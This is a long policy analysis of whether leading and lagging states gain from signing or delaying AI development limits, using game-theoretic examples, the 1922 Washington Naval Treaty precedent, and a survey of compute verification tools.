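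Equally capable models wouldn't make the countries equal. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. A laggard that negotiated only over model capability would leave this difference in growth unaddressed.

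How fast the ceiling rises also matters. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 units and the laggard has 40, with computing power as a stand-in for capability. The ceiling starts at 100, the leader stays at the ceiling, and the laggard can grow by 40% a year.

| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Time until the laggard draws level |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 30% | 12.4 years |
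| 40% | never |

At 40%, the common ceiling has become a fixed ratio of 5 to 2. A leader could therefore accept a common ceiling in principle and still keep most of its advantage by insisting on a fast schedule. The laggard would prefer a slow schedule, at least until it had caught up.

Someone has to set this pace, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A doesn't say how such decisions would be made. Plan A details how governments would monitor chips, but the post calls it "only half of a deal" because it lacks decision procedures. The MIRI draft does specify who votes and who can block a change. Such clear rules may be harder to win support for, because an American president would have to defend a Chinese veto in public.

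Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement also disagreed about algorithmic progress. One complained that Plan A does nothing to stop researchers from finding much more efficient ways to train AI. Another called this overstated and pointed to the plan's measures for slowing such progress. A third preferred a variant that heavily restricts the chip supply and lets algorithms advance, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

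Plan A's disclosure rules for companies should better inform the public, but they would also reveal the leader's methods to the laggard. In the earlier example, they would remove the whole 1.9-fold advantage in algorithms. American companies that guard their methods would lose more than Chinese companies that already publish their models.

### Paying the laggard to hold back

A laggard that would lose from a freeze might still sign if the leader gave it something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary) studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

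In the model, two rivals build up knowledge over time and choose at each step whether to do research. Neither knows when the next breakthrough will come. Small advances bring immediate benefits, though some have side effects that harm both sides. The first to reach a major milestone, such as AI that transforms the economy and the military balance, wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss.

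Sharing technology saves both sides from making the same discoveries twice, and it reduces accidents because the leader has already tested what it passes on. The leader benefits because the laggard stays out of the race for the most dangerous technology, while the laggard gets a steady supply of useful knowledge.

Stafford and Trager show why paying the laggard in cash can fail. To take invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100, the laggard has a 30% chance of winning it, and racing costs 10. The laggard's attempt is then worth 20. Each year it sits out, its chance of winning falls by ten percentage points.

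If the leader pays 20 at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader promises to pay at the end of the year, the laggard's attempt will be worth only 10 by then and nothing a year later, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. An outside authority could enforce the contract, but none exists for two great powers.

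Shared knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard capable of racing. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing from a position strong enough to worry the leader. Both sides therefore have a continuing reason to keep their promises. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. When small advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out of the race, since it would gain little along the way and probably lose at the end. When small advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. The laggard then has more reason to race, but a leader far ahead has little reason to share discoveries to keep it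 out. If the laggard is too close, its own chance of winning may be worth more than anything the leader would share.

This gives a laggard a legitimate reason to wait, because its rival may take it seriously only once it has closed part of the gap. It also gives both sides a reason to act before the gap moves outside the range where a bargain works.

Stafford and Trager cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real case. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build the weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also contributed to this restraint. Critics argue that the civilian help sometimes spread weapons technology.

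That criticism is more serious for AI. A reactor and a bomb need different facilities, but a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one. In Gan's equation, sharing raises the rate at which the laggard learns from the leader, so the leader could pause for less time if the deal collapsed. Leaders might share safety methods and finished applications first, since these reveal less about how to train a stronger model.

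### Chips and catch-up allowances

Chips are another possible form of compensation. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. He did not ask for restraint in AI development in return, but the debate that followed shows how American critics might respond to a trade of chips for restraint.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, argued that the number of chips sold to China mattered more than the decision to sell. It said millions of H200s could upend the AI race, while small shipments would give Washington leverage and preserve its advantage. FDD (2025), a hawkish think tank, called the sales a concession in both the short and long term, because Chinese firms would get better hardware at once and future governments would find it harder to refuse further sales. It also warned that American components had helped China's military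 AI programme.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes judging sales by total computing power. Current rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind but do little to limit how many it can buy. In the example where the leader has 100 units and the laggard has 40, selling the laggard ten more reduces the leader's advantage from 2.5 times the laggard's computing power to 2 times. If the leader's own companies would otherwise have bought those chips, the leader would have had 110 units to the laggard's 40, so the sale reduces its advantage from 2.75 times to 2.

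Anthropic favours tight export controls. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and copying American models. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But the underlying objection applies to any deal that offers chips in return for restraint, because the leader would be giving the laggard what it needs to race. Putting the chips in inspected data centres, as in the MIRI draft, would partly answer this objection, but it would not help much if the laggard expelled the inspectors and kept the chips.

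A treaty could instead let the laggard catch up on a schedule. The leader might stay at 100 units while the laggard rises from 40 to 55, 70, 85 and then 100 over four years. This would give the laggard a reason to sign now, because it would not need to delay talks to catch up.

The leader worries that the laggard will benefit from the early steps and then leave. If it left after three years, the gap would have shrunk from 60 units to 15, and the leader would have built nothing in the meantime. The laggard worries that the leader will cancel the later steps after a change of government. Making each step conditional on a successful inspection would reassure the leader, but it might alarm the laggard if the leader could delay an inspection by arguing over its results.

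Dates are easy to check, as Finke notes of fixed time limits in general. But a schedule based only on dates would raise the laggard's limit even if AI had become more dangerous since the signing.

### The Washington Naval Conference

The naval powers faced many of these choices a century ago. On 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with an unexpectedly specific proposal that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships and battlecruisers for ten years and scrap many of those they had. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction.

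Hughes wanted to base the limits on existing strength, which he took to be 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. His plan thus combined a freeze in place with a fixed ratio for later replacements. The eventual treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each and Japan 315,000. The MIRI draft cites the treaty as a precedent for limits below present levels because it required the powers to scrap dozens of ships.

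Existing strength proved hard to define. The United States had many large ships in its yards, and Hughes counted the work already done on them. Japanese naval experts objected because leaving out unfinished ships would have made the American fleet look smaller and supported a higher ratio for Japan. Negotiators could have the same argument about AI data centres under construction and chips on order.

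Japan demanded a fleet ratio of 10:7 with the United States instead of 10:6. Its navy believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 10:7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of the Japanese fleet, just below that mark, and at 10:6 it would be 1.67 times as large. Under the final tonnage limits, the difference between the two ratios came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, which Japanese officers thought could decide a war.

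The dispute sharpened over the *Mutsu*, one of the most powerful battleships in the world. Hughes had listed it among the unfinished ships to be scrapped. Japan replied that the navy had commissioned it in October, a few weeks before the conference, and that ordinary citizens had helped pay for it. Any Japanese government would have found it hard to scrap the ship.

Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. To preserve the ratio between the fleets, the United States then completed two more modern battleships and scrapped two old ones. Britain won the right to build two new ships and would scrap four older ones when the new ones were ready. The exception for Japan, the laggard, therefore added four modern battleships to the other two fleets. Under a freeze, a ship's completion date can determine whether a country keeps it, so later negotiators might choose a baseline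 date before the talks begin.

Japan accepted 10:6 in December in exchange for a limit on naval bases. Under Article XIX of the treaty, the United States could not strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not do so in Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar restrictions on several of its own islands. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt, but Hawaii lies about 6,000 kilometres from Japan. An American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without a strong base near its destination, which made Japan's 60% ratio more useful in its home waters.

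The Japanese negotiators did not know that Herbert Yardley's American codebreaking office was reading Tokyo's telegrams. One from late November showed that Japan would, if necessary, settle for 10:6 with an agreement on Pacific fortifications. Hughes could therefore hold out for that lower ratio without much fear that the talks would collapse.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted because he believed Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Without a treaty, the ratio might have become much worse than 10:6. This is the second case in the example above, in which the leader can build faster and a fixed ratio protects the laggard. But Congress might have stopped paying for the American ships, so Japan may have given up more than it needed to.

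The settlement suggests that a leader can compensate a laggard without changing the ratio between them. Hughes kept the 5:3 ratio but gave up bases that would have made the American advantage easier to use. A similar concession in AI might restrict how the leader uses its stronger systems. MIRI's staged plan begins with several such commitments, including a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That promise would be harder to verify than a ban on new fortifications, which take years to build and stay in one place.

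The Washington Naval Treaty also left a gap, much as a limit on chips does if it leaves algorithms unrestricted. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it capped only the size and gun calibre of each ship. The American, British and Japanese navies soon built cruisers up to those limits, and Japan could compete in this class without breaking the 5:3 ratio. The powers had to negotiate again in London in 1930 to limit total cruiser tonnage.

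Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the 60% ratio. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, opposed it in Washington and later led its critics at home. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

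## Comparing an agreement now with an agreement later

Japan accepted the 10:6 ratio partly because its chief delegate expected worse terms later. A government deciding whether to sign a limit on AI similarly has to compare the terms available now with those it expects later. It also has to account for the racing that would continue in the meantime.

Much of the theory on this comes from research on war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. He gave two main answers. States know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to mislead each other about both. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. The same two problems can keep rivals racing even when an agreement on AI would leave both better off.

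### A year of waiting in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers. The leader and the laggard have 100 points to divide between them. A deal signed today would reflect their present strength and give the leader 65 points and the laggard 35. If they delay, they race for a year and then sign a deal that reflects their strength at that time. Each side loses 3 points during the year, and there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

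If the laggard is catching up, next year's deal might be an even split. The laggard then has a 90% chance of receiving 50 points, which is worth 45, and it loses 3 points by racing. Waiting is worth 42 to the laggard and signing now is worth 35, so it stalls. The leader would also end up with 42, 23 less than it could have today.

If the leader is pulling away instead, next year's deal might be 80 to 20. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 80 − 3 = 69 to the leader, slightly more than the 65 it would get from a deal today. The laggard would get 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 by waiting, so it would much rather take 35 today.

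| | Sign today | Wait while the gap narrows | Wait while the gap grows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leader | 65 | 42 | 69 |
| Laggard | 35 | 42 | 15 |

The leader starts equally far ahead in both cases, so only the direction of the gap decides which side stalls.

To find out how much danger a side would tolerate, let *s* be its share today, *s′* its share next year, *c* the cost of the year and *r* the risk of catastrophe. Waiting pays if

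(1 − r) · s′ − c > s

which means that the risk must be below

r = 1 − (s + c) / s′

A laggard that expects an even split later would sign today only if it put the risk above 24%. A leader that expects 80 points later would sign today if it put the risk above 15%. The leader would tolerate less risk because it has proportionally less to gain by waiting. Its share would rise by less than a quarter, while the laggard's would rise by more than two fifths.

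The earlier comparison of the two sides' beliefs left out the downsides of racing. With those included, a small improvement in terms no longer justifies a delay.

| Risk of catastrophe during the year | Laggard waits only if it expects more than | Leader waits only if it expects more than |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 38 | 68 |
| 10% | 42 | 76 |
| 20% | 48 | 85 |
| 30% | 54 | 97 |

At a 10% risk, both sides do better by signing today if the leader's share next year would be from 58 to 76 points. This range widens as the risk rises. If the risk were above 32%, the leader wouldn't wait even to get all 100 points.

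But each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, and the two may differ. In the case where the gap is narrowing, suppose the leader's advisers put the risk at 30% and the laggard's put it at 10%. Waiting is then worth only 32 to the leader, which would accept any share above that to avoid another year of racing. A laggard that learned this could hold out for much more than 42. A frightened government may therefore sign sooner but get worse terms. This gives it a reason to look calmer than it is, so a president's public indifference to AI risk is weak evidence of what his advisers believe.

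### Why a better offer may not settle it

When the laggard is catching up, the leader could improve its offer, as in the earlier example. Both sides would do better with a 55 to 45 split today than by waiting. But the leader may have good reasons not to offer that split.

One reason is that the leader can't be sure how fast the laggard is catching up. A laggard that expects to remain at 35 would get only 28.5 by waiting, so it would accept 35 today. But it could pretend to be catching up quickly and demand 42. If the leader gives in, it keeps 58. If it refuses, a bluffing laggard backs down and the leader gets 65, but a truthful laggard waits and the leader ends up with 42. Refusing is the better gamble if the leader puts the chance that the laggard is telling the truth below about 30%. Some leaders who refuse will be wrong, and both sides will then spend a year racing that they could have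 avoided.

Two sides that know all the facts can still fail to reach an agreement if they can't commit to keeping it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a side that is strong now and expects to weaken. It could use its strength to lock in a good outcome, and to prevent this, the weaker side has to promise it at least as much. But the weaker side would have to keep part of that promise later, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it will then do better by breaking it. The side that is strong now can foresee this, so it locks in what it can.

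In the invented example, the two sides divide 100 points every year for ten years. The leader can claim 65 this year, but only 50 in each later year if it lets the laggard rise. It would then lose 15 points a year for nine years, or 135 in all. The laggard has only 35 points this year to offer as compensation. The other 100 would have to come from promises about later years, when the laggard could insist on an even split instead. The leader would therefore do better to act now to keep its 65 points a year, as long as it lost fewer than 100 points by doing so.

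An agreement is easier to reach when the shift is slower. If the laggard gained only three points a year for five years, the leader would lose three points in each of the nine years after letting it rise for one year, or 27 in total. The laggard could make up for that loss out of this year's 35 points, and the two sides could make a similar bargain the next year.

Powell sees this mechanism in both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. A leader in AI has options besides war, such as cutting off the laggard's chips, sabotaging its data centres or racing for an advantage that the laggard could never undo. But war is still possible, and the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything).

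A treaty can reduce the commitment problem if it stops the shift in power. If a freeze kept both chips and algorithms at their current levels, neither side would grow stronger, so neither would gain a new reason to break the deal later. However, as Fearon pointed out in 1998, both sides have a reason to bargain harder over terms that will last.

The laggard faces the same problem when the leader is the one gaining. It may be eager to sign at 65 to 35, but if the treaty allows the leader's research to continue, the leader could demand 80 to 20 a year later. The laggard should therefore care more about stopping the leader's growth than about gaining a few extra points at signing.

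This theory implies that a rising laggard wants peace and time. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that weak, rising states have sometimes gone to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. They object that earlier theories of war did not explain how a state's growth depends on the international economy. The objection applies well to AI, where the leader has some control over how fast the laggard rises. A laggard that relies on foreign chips can't count on continued growth if the leader might cut off the supply. It may want to sign quickly, or do something more drastic, even while it is catching up.

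### Two models of the race

In the invented example, each side chooses between signing and waiting, and the danger of racing is taken as given. Two published models examine more closely how dangerous racing is and whether that danger would persuade rivals to hold back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to the economy and the military. Each country chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of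 being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. For instance, if first place is worth 80, second place is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one, the gain is 0.25 × 60 = 15. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 15, both accelerate, although both would have been better off at the normal pace. If it lowers the payoff by more than 15, each country would hold back if it expected the other to do so, and accelerate otherwise.

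As in the invented example, a danger both sides recognise makes both more willing to accept limits in the model. But the two countries can keep racing even when they agree that the danger outweighs the prize. The model is less useful for judging who gains from delay, because its countries are identical and neither has a lead to protect. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending it to include unequal payoffs and differing views of the danger.

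The repeated version of the game is more informative about timing. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI progress. If one breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on.

Keep the numbers above, with the danger costing 5. In each round before AGI arrives, both countries earn 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate. A country that breaks the agreement earns 6 in that round. The formula that Abraham and colleagues derive then gives these values:

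| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 86 | 68 |
| 50% | 54 | 56.5 |

Punishment deters a country from breaking the agreement less when AGI is close, because AGI may arrive before the punishment matters. Each row assumes that the chance of AGI arriving in the next round stays constant, so the table doesn't follow one race from beginning to end. Still, it suggests that both the leader and the laggard would find an agreement harder to keep if they waited until AGI was close.

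Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about restraint. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes a race extremely dangerous. Rivals might attack to stop the project, and its builders might lose control of the system. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to end liberal democracy at home.

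Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the cautious state gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts their description.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

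The conclusion depends heavily on how much each state values racing. If racing alone were worth 9 and a race between both were worth 6, a state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government that trusted its safety methods and expected to win might assign values like these.

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state races despite a serious risk. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. The United States might choose differently if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

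In the invented example, when the gap is growing and the leader refuses to sign, the laggard expects to end up with only 15 points. It might therefore prefer to attack the leader's data centres, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. A leader that waits should therefore add the risk of war to the 10% risk of catastrophe. If war, like catastrophe, would leave nothing to divide, an extra risk of just over five percentage points would make signing the better choice.

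### Why the leader may want to wait

A leader may delay because it hopes to win outright. If it expected to have all 100 points next year, waiting would be worth 87 to it, compared with the 65 it could have today. But it would have to be fairly confident of winning. If it thought the laggard was just as likely to draw level as it was to win outright itself, it would expect 75 points on average, and waiting would be worth 64.5, slightly less than it could have today.

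Other arguments for widening the lead first don't require outright victory. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes competition with China as a contest with no finish line. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and preventing distillation. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks these talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

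Anthropic's case rests partly on safety. When rivals are closely matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable US lead would ease both problems. It would also give Washington more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the American think tank that published the recommendations by Fist and colleagues, makes a similar argument. It estimates that stronger policies could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. American companies could then move computing power from automated AI research to safety and security work, or to products that benefit the public. The government would have more time to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. IFP wants the United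 States to discuss verification with China in the meantime.

Whether the leader gains from delay depends on how likely its lead is to grow. In the invented example, suppose the leader spends the year trying to get from 65 to 80 points and stays at 65 if it fails. Waiting is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 70%. If failure means that the laggard catches up, the chance must be above 85%.

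Success may not be so likely. About seven months of the lead in IFP's best case come from an American industry estimate and depend on companies being able to counter distillation. IFP also warns that China could erase much of the lead by stealing a leading model. It notes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread anyway. A longer lead would then only postpone the need for an agreement.

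A leader that plans to use its whole lead for safety work also can't count on having that lead when it negotiates. If it built a lead of 24 months and then slowed down for safety work until the laggard was only six months behind, it would have lost most of its leverage, though the safety work might well be worth that loss.

If the laggard believed the leader's plan would work, it would want to sign immediately, while it could still get 35 points. If it had to wait, it would have good reason to doubt any promise from a leader that was still growing stronger. It might also try harder to build its own chips or steal the leader's models, which would make the plan less likely to succeed.

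In the example, the leader can't justify waiting forever. Once it could sign for 80 points, waiting another year would make sense only if it expected more than 92. As its share grows, it has less left to gain and would lose more in a catastrophe. A leader that still delayed would probably be hoping for dominance, or would think the yearly risk of catastrophe was much lower than 10%.

### How both sides could miss their chance

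So far, the example has assumed that the two sides can still make a deal next year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. He bases his analysis on a draft treaty from MIRI, where he works, that would limit training and require inspections of large chip clusters. He identifies 15 developments that would make such a plan harder to carry out and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse.

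| Development | Effect on a later agreement | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to owners nobody tracks | Inspectors can't account for enough of them | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms need fewer chips | Developers can train dangerous models on small, hidden clusters | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Inspectors must also control who runs it | Almost impossible |
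| The economy comes to depend on AI | Limits cost more money and public support | With difficulty |
| States refuse inspections | No side can prove that it is complying | Yes |

A trained model is dangerous because it takes far fewer chips to run than to train. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors have a good chance of finding, but a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model in good faith, it could not reliably prove to its rival that no copies were left.

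Better algorithms would weaken any limit on training. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that now needs 100 times the permitted computing power would come within the limit in about four years. At the fastest rate, a factor of 60 a year, it would take less than 14 months. These estimates are too far apart to establish how long governments have, but even the slowest rate would noticeably weaken a limit over a few years of stalling.

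According to Barnett, nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. He therefore recommends that governments start now to track chips, develop ways to monitor them and talk to each other, without yet halting AI development.

Another argument for acting early is that relatively few organisations are involved. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, compares AI with trade. He argues that American tariffs failed to change companies' behaviour as intended because firms rerouted their supply chains through other countries. That trade involved about 50,000 exporters, while perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China account for the most advanced AI. Andrade expects a rule made now to bind them but doubts that it would in five years. His essay offers little evidence for the five-year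 figure, but the number of relevant organisations is likely to grow as open-weight models spread.

The invented example can include the chance that a deal becomes impossible. If losing the deal would cut each side's outcome next year by 40%, a laggard that was catching up would still wait unless it thought the chance was above 39%. A leader that was pulling away would sign once the chance passed 14%, since waiting would otherwise gain it only four points. If both governments took Barnett's warning seriously, the leader might therefore change its mind first.

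However, some conditions for an agreement could improve with time. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might accept them if they seemed the only way to avoid a catastrophe. A serious accident could persuade leaders, as long as it left them able to respond. But by then, inspections might no longer be able to find all the chips or contain the models that mattered.

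Less ambitious agreements would remain possible for longer. Two governments could still set up a hotline for AI accidents or agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, even if thousands of people had copies of a dangerous model. Barnett's argument applies mainly to agreements that limit AI development itself, because those depend on finding the chips and controlling what people train on them.

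## How ready verification changes the value of waiting

At the end of 2026, inspectors could probably confirm that a known data centre had shut down, but they could not reliably confirm that a working one was obeying a limit on training. The two governments could therefore check a complete halt fairly soon. A more selective deal would have to wait for better tools, and the gap between the two sides would keep changing in the meantime.

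### What inspectors can do so far

IFP judges that no technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem, and most of their promising ideas have not yet become working prototypes. Inspectors could meter a data centre's power draw, or rerun a small sample of the declared work and compare the results. More speculatively, an AI inspector could read a rival's confidential records, report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

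Other designs put the checks inside the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could certify that a model's training stayed under an agreed compute limit without revealing the exact amount used. It could also enforce the limit by blocking work that would exceed it.

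*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing tools are good enough for domestic rules such as those in the EU's AI Act, but a treaty between rivals would need tools that are still in early research. Checks on AI research itself are also at an early stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might work and warns that such studies could also guide evaders.

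| Method | State in late 2026 | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | In use, reliable for large sites | Finding big undeclared data centres |
| Cloud companies' records and customer checks | Ready to use | Domestic reporting and licensing rules |
| Inspectors who confirm that chips are off | Little new technology needed, but states must admit the inspectors | A complete halt at declared sites |
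| Meters and reruns of declared work | Mostly designs | Limits on training that let AI services continue |
| Counters and locks inside chips | Early research | A selective treaty between rivals |
| Checks on research | Early proposals | Limits on better algorithms |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If serious work began now, a treaty that relied on them could start between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meters and reruns could be ready sooner, because engineers can add them to existing data centres.

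Hidden chips may remain a problem even when verification is ready. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They think inspectors can control a declared site, since its power can always be cut, and can track new chips, since only a few companies make the essential parts. Undeclared sites are harder to find. Satellites reliably detect those above about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Using public records and satellite images, Epoch AI has located the sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

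Funding is also short. IFP proposes shared test hardware, a pilot data centre designed for verification, and prizes for teams that cheat successfully on mock agreements. A good prototyping cluster alone might cost tens of millions of dollars. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of CAISI, which would lead much of this work, at $15 million. IFP wants that raised to at least $84 million. If the two governments strike a deal before the tools exist, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

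Both governments also have to accept the tools, which they have hardly begun to discuss. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which officials discussed in September, was still not operating in mid-November. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

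### A delay that comes with the deal

In the earlier example, the laggard could have 35 points by signing today, or expect 42 by racing for another year and then signing at 50 to 50. If the checks take a year to build, it can sign today, avoid accusations of stalling, and keep racing while engineers finish the equipment, because neither side will stop until it can see that the other has stopped. The split will be even by the time the limits take effect, so the laggard can still expect 42 points.

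If verification is ready, signing today fixes the split at 65 to 35. To gain the same year of delay, the laggard has to publicly reject a workable deal. The table assumes that the gap closes evenly over the year.

| Months needed to build the checks | Signing now is worth to the leader | Signing now is worth to the laggard | Months the laggard must openly refuse to reach an even split |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
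| 0 | 65 | 35 | 12 |
| 3 | 59 | 37 | 9 |
| 6 | 53 | 39 | 6 |
| 12 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

Finished tools could thus be worth 23 points to the leader, but only if the laggard signs. The laggard still gains seven points by waiting, so it will sign only if it would lose more than that by openly refusing. The leader might respond to a refusal with tighter export controls, for example, and more easily persuade its allies to join in. If both sides put the risk of catastrophe at 20% instead of 10%, waiting is worth only 37 points to the laggard, and a penalty of just over two points would be enough to make it sign.

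A leader that didn't want to wait for the tools could propose a complete halt, which inspectors could check with simpler methods. But a halt would also stop useful AI services. If that took ten points from each side, the leader would still prefer the halt (55 points) to a year of racing (42). The laggard would get only 25 from the halt, so it would have even more reason to refuse. IFP, looking at the same problem from the industry's side, worries that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could turn out to mean pausing it.

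When the gap is growing, the leader benefits from slow work on verification. In the example, the leader gets 69 points if the limits bind in a year and 65 if they bind today, while the laggard gets 15 instead of 35. The leader can therefore sign at once and still gain from the delay if the engineers take their time. A side that expects to be stronger next year has little reason to hurry them. A government can hide this motive fairly easily, because verification is difficult and it can always ask for another test.

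### What a refusal reveals

Once both sides have working verification tools, the side that is behind can no longer stall by claiming that nobody can check compliance. If it still refuses to talk, the refusal is stronger evidence that it is playing for time.

Suppose the leader thinks the laggard is equally likely to be sincere or stalling. A stalling laggard would refuse a ready verification scheme nine times out of ten, and a sincere laggard three times out of ten. A refusal then raises the leader's estimate of the chance that the laggard is stalling from 50% to 75%. But if a sincere laggard would refuse six times out of ten because it had other objections, the estimate rises only to 60%.

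The laggard may object that the verification equipment could contain a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on verification chips, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A suspicious state might insist on designing the equipment jointly from scratch. It might also ask for two processors in each device, one made by each side, with the device locking if their results differed. These requests are reasonable, but they would also give a laggard that wants to stall a respectable reason to delay for several years.

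A government might refuse because it doubts that inspectors could find the leader's hidden chips, or because it dislikes the terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask whether it could be enforced. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) shows how a change of leadership or social unrest can open the way to arms control. A government that refuses this year may therefore accept next year for reasons unrelated to the gap in AI.

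The leader can learn more by changing the offer. A laggard that fears sabotage should be interested in joint design, and one that fears spying should prefer checks that reveal less. A laggard that rejects every change to the inspections but is more receptive to any proposal with a later starting date is probably waiting to catch up.

### Harder bargaining over lasting terms

Two governments may take longer to agree on a verified deal even when both want one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states must settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and that bargaining and enforcement affect each other.

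His model has two stages. First, each state holds out for the deal it prefers, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. Second, they have to keep the deal, which they will do if each values future cooperation more than what it could gain by cheating. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating becomes less attractive. But the terms will also apply for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for good ones.

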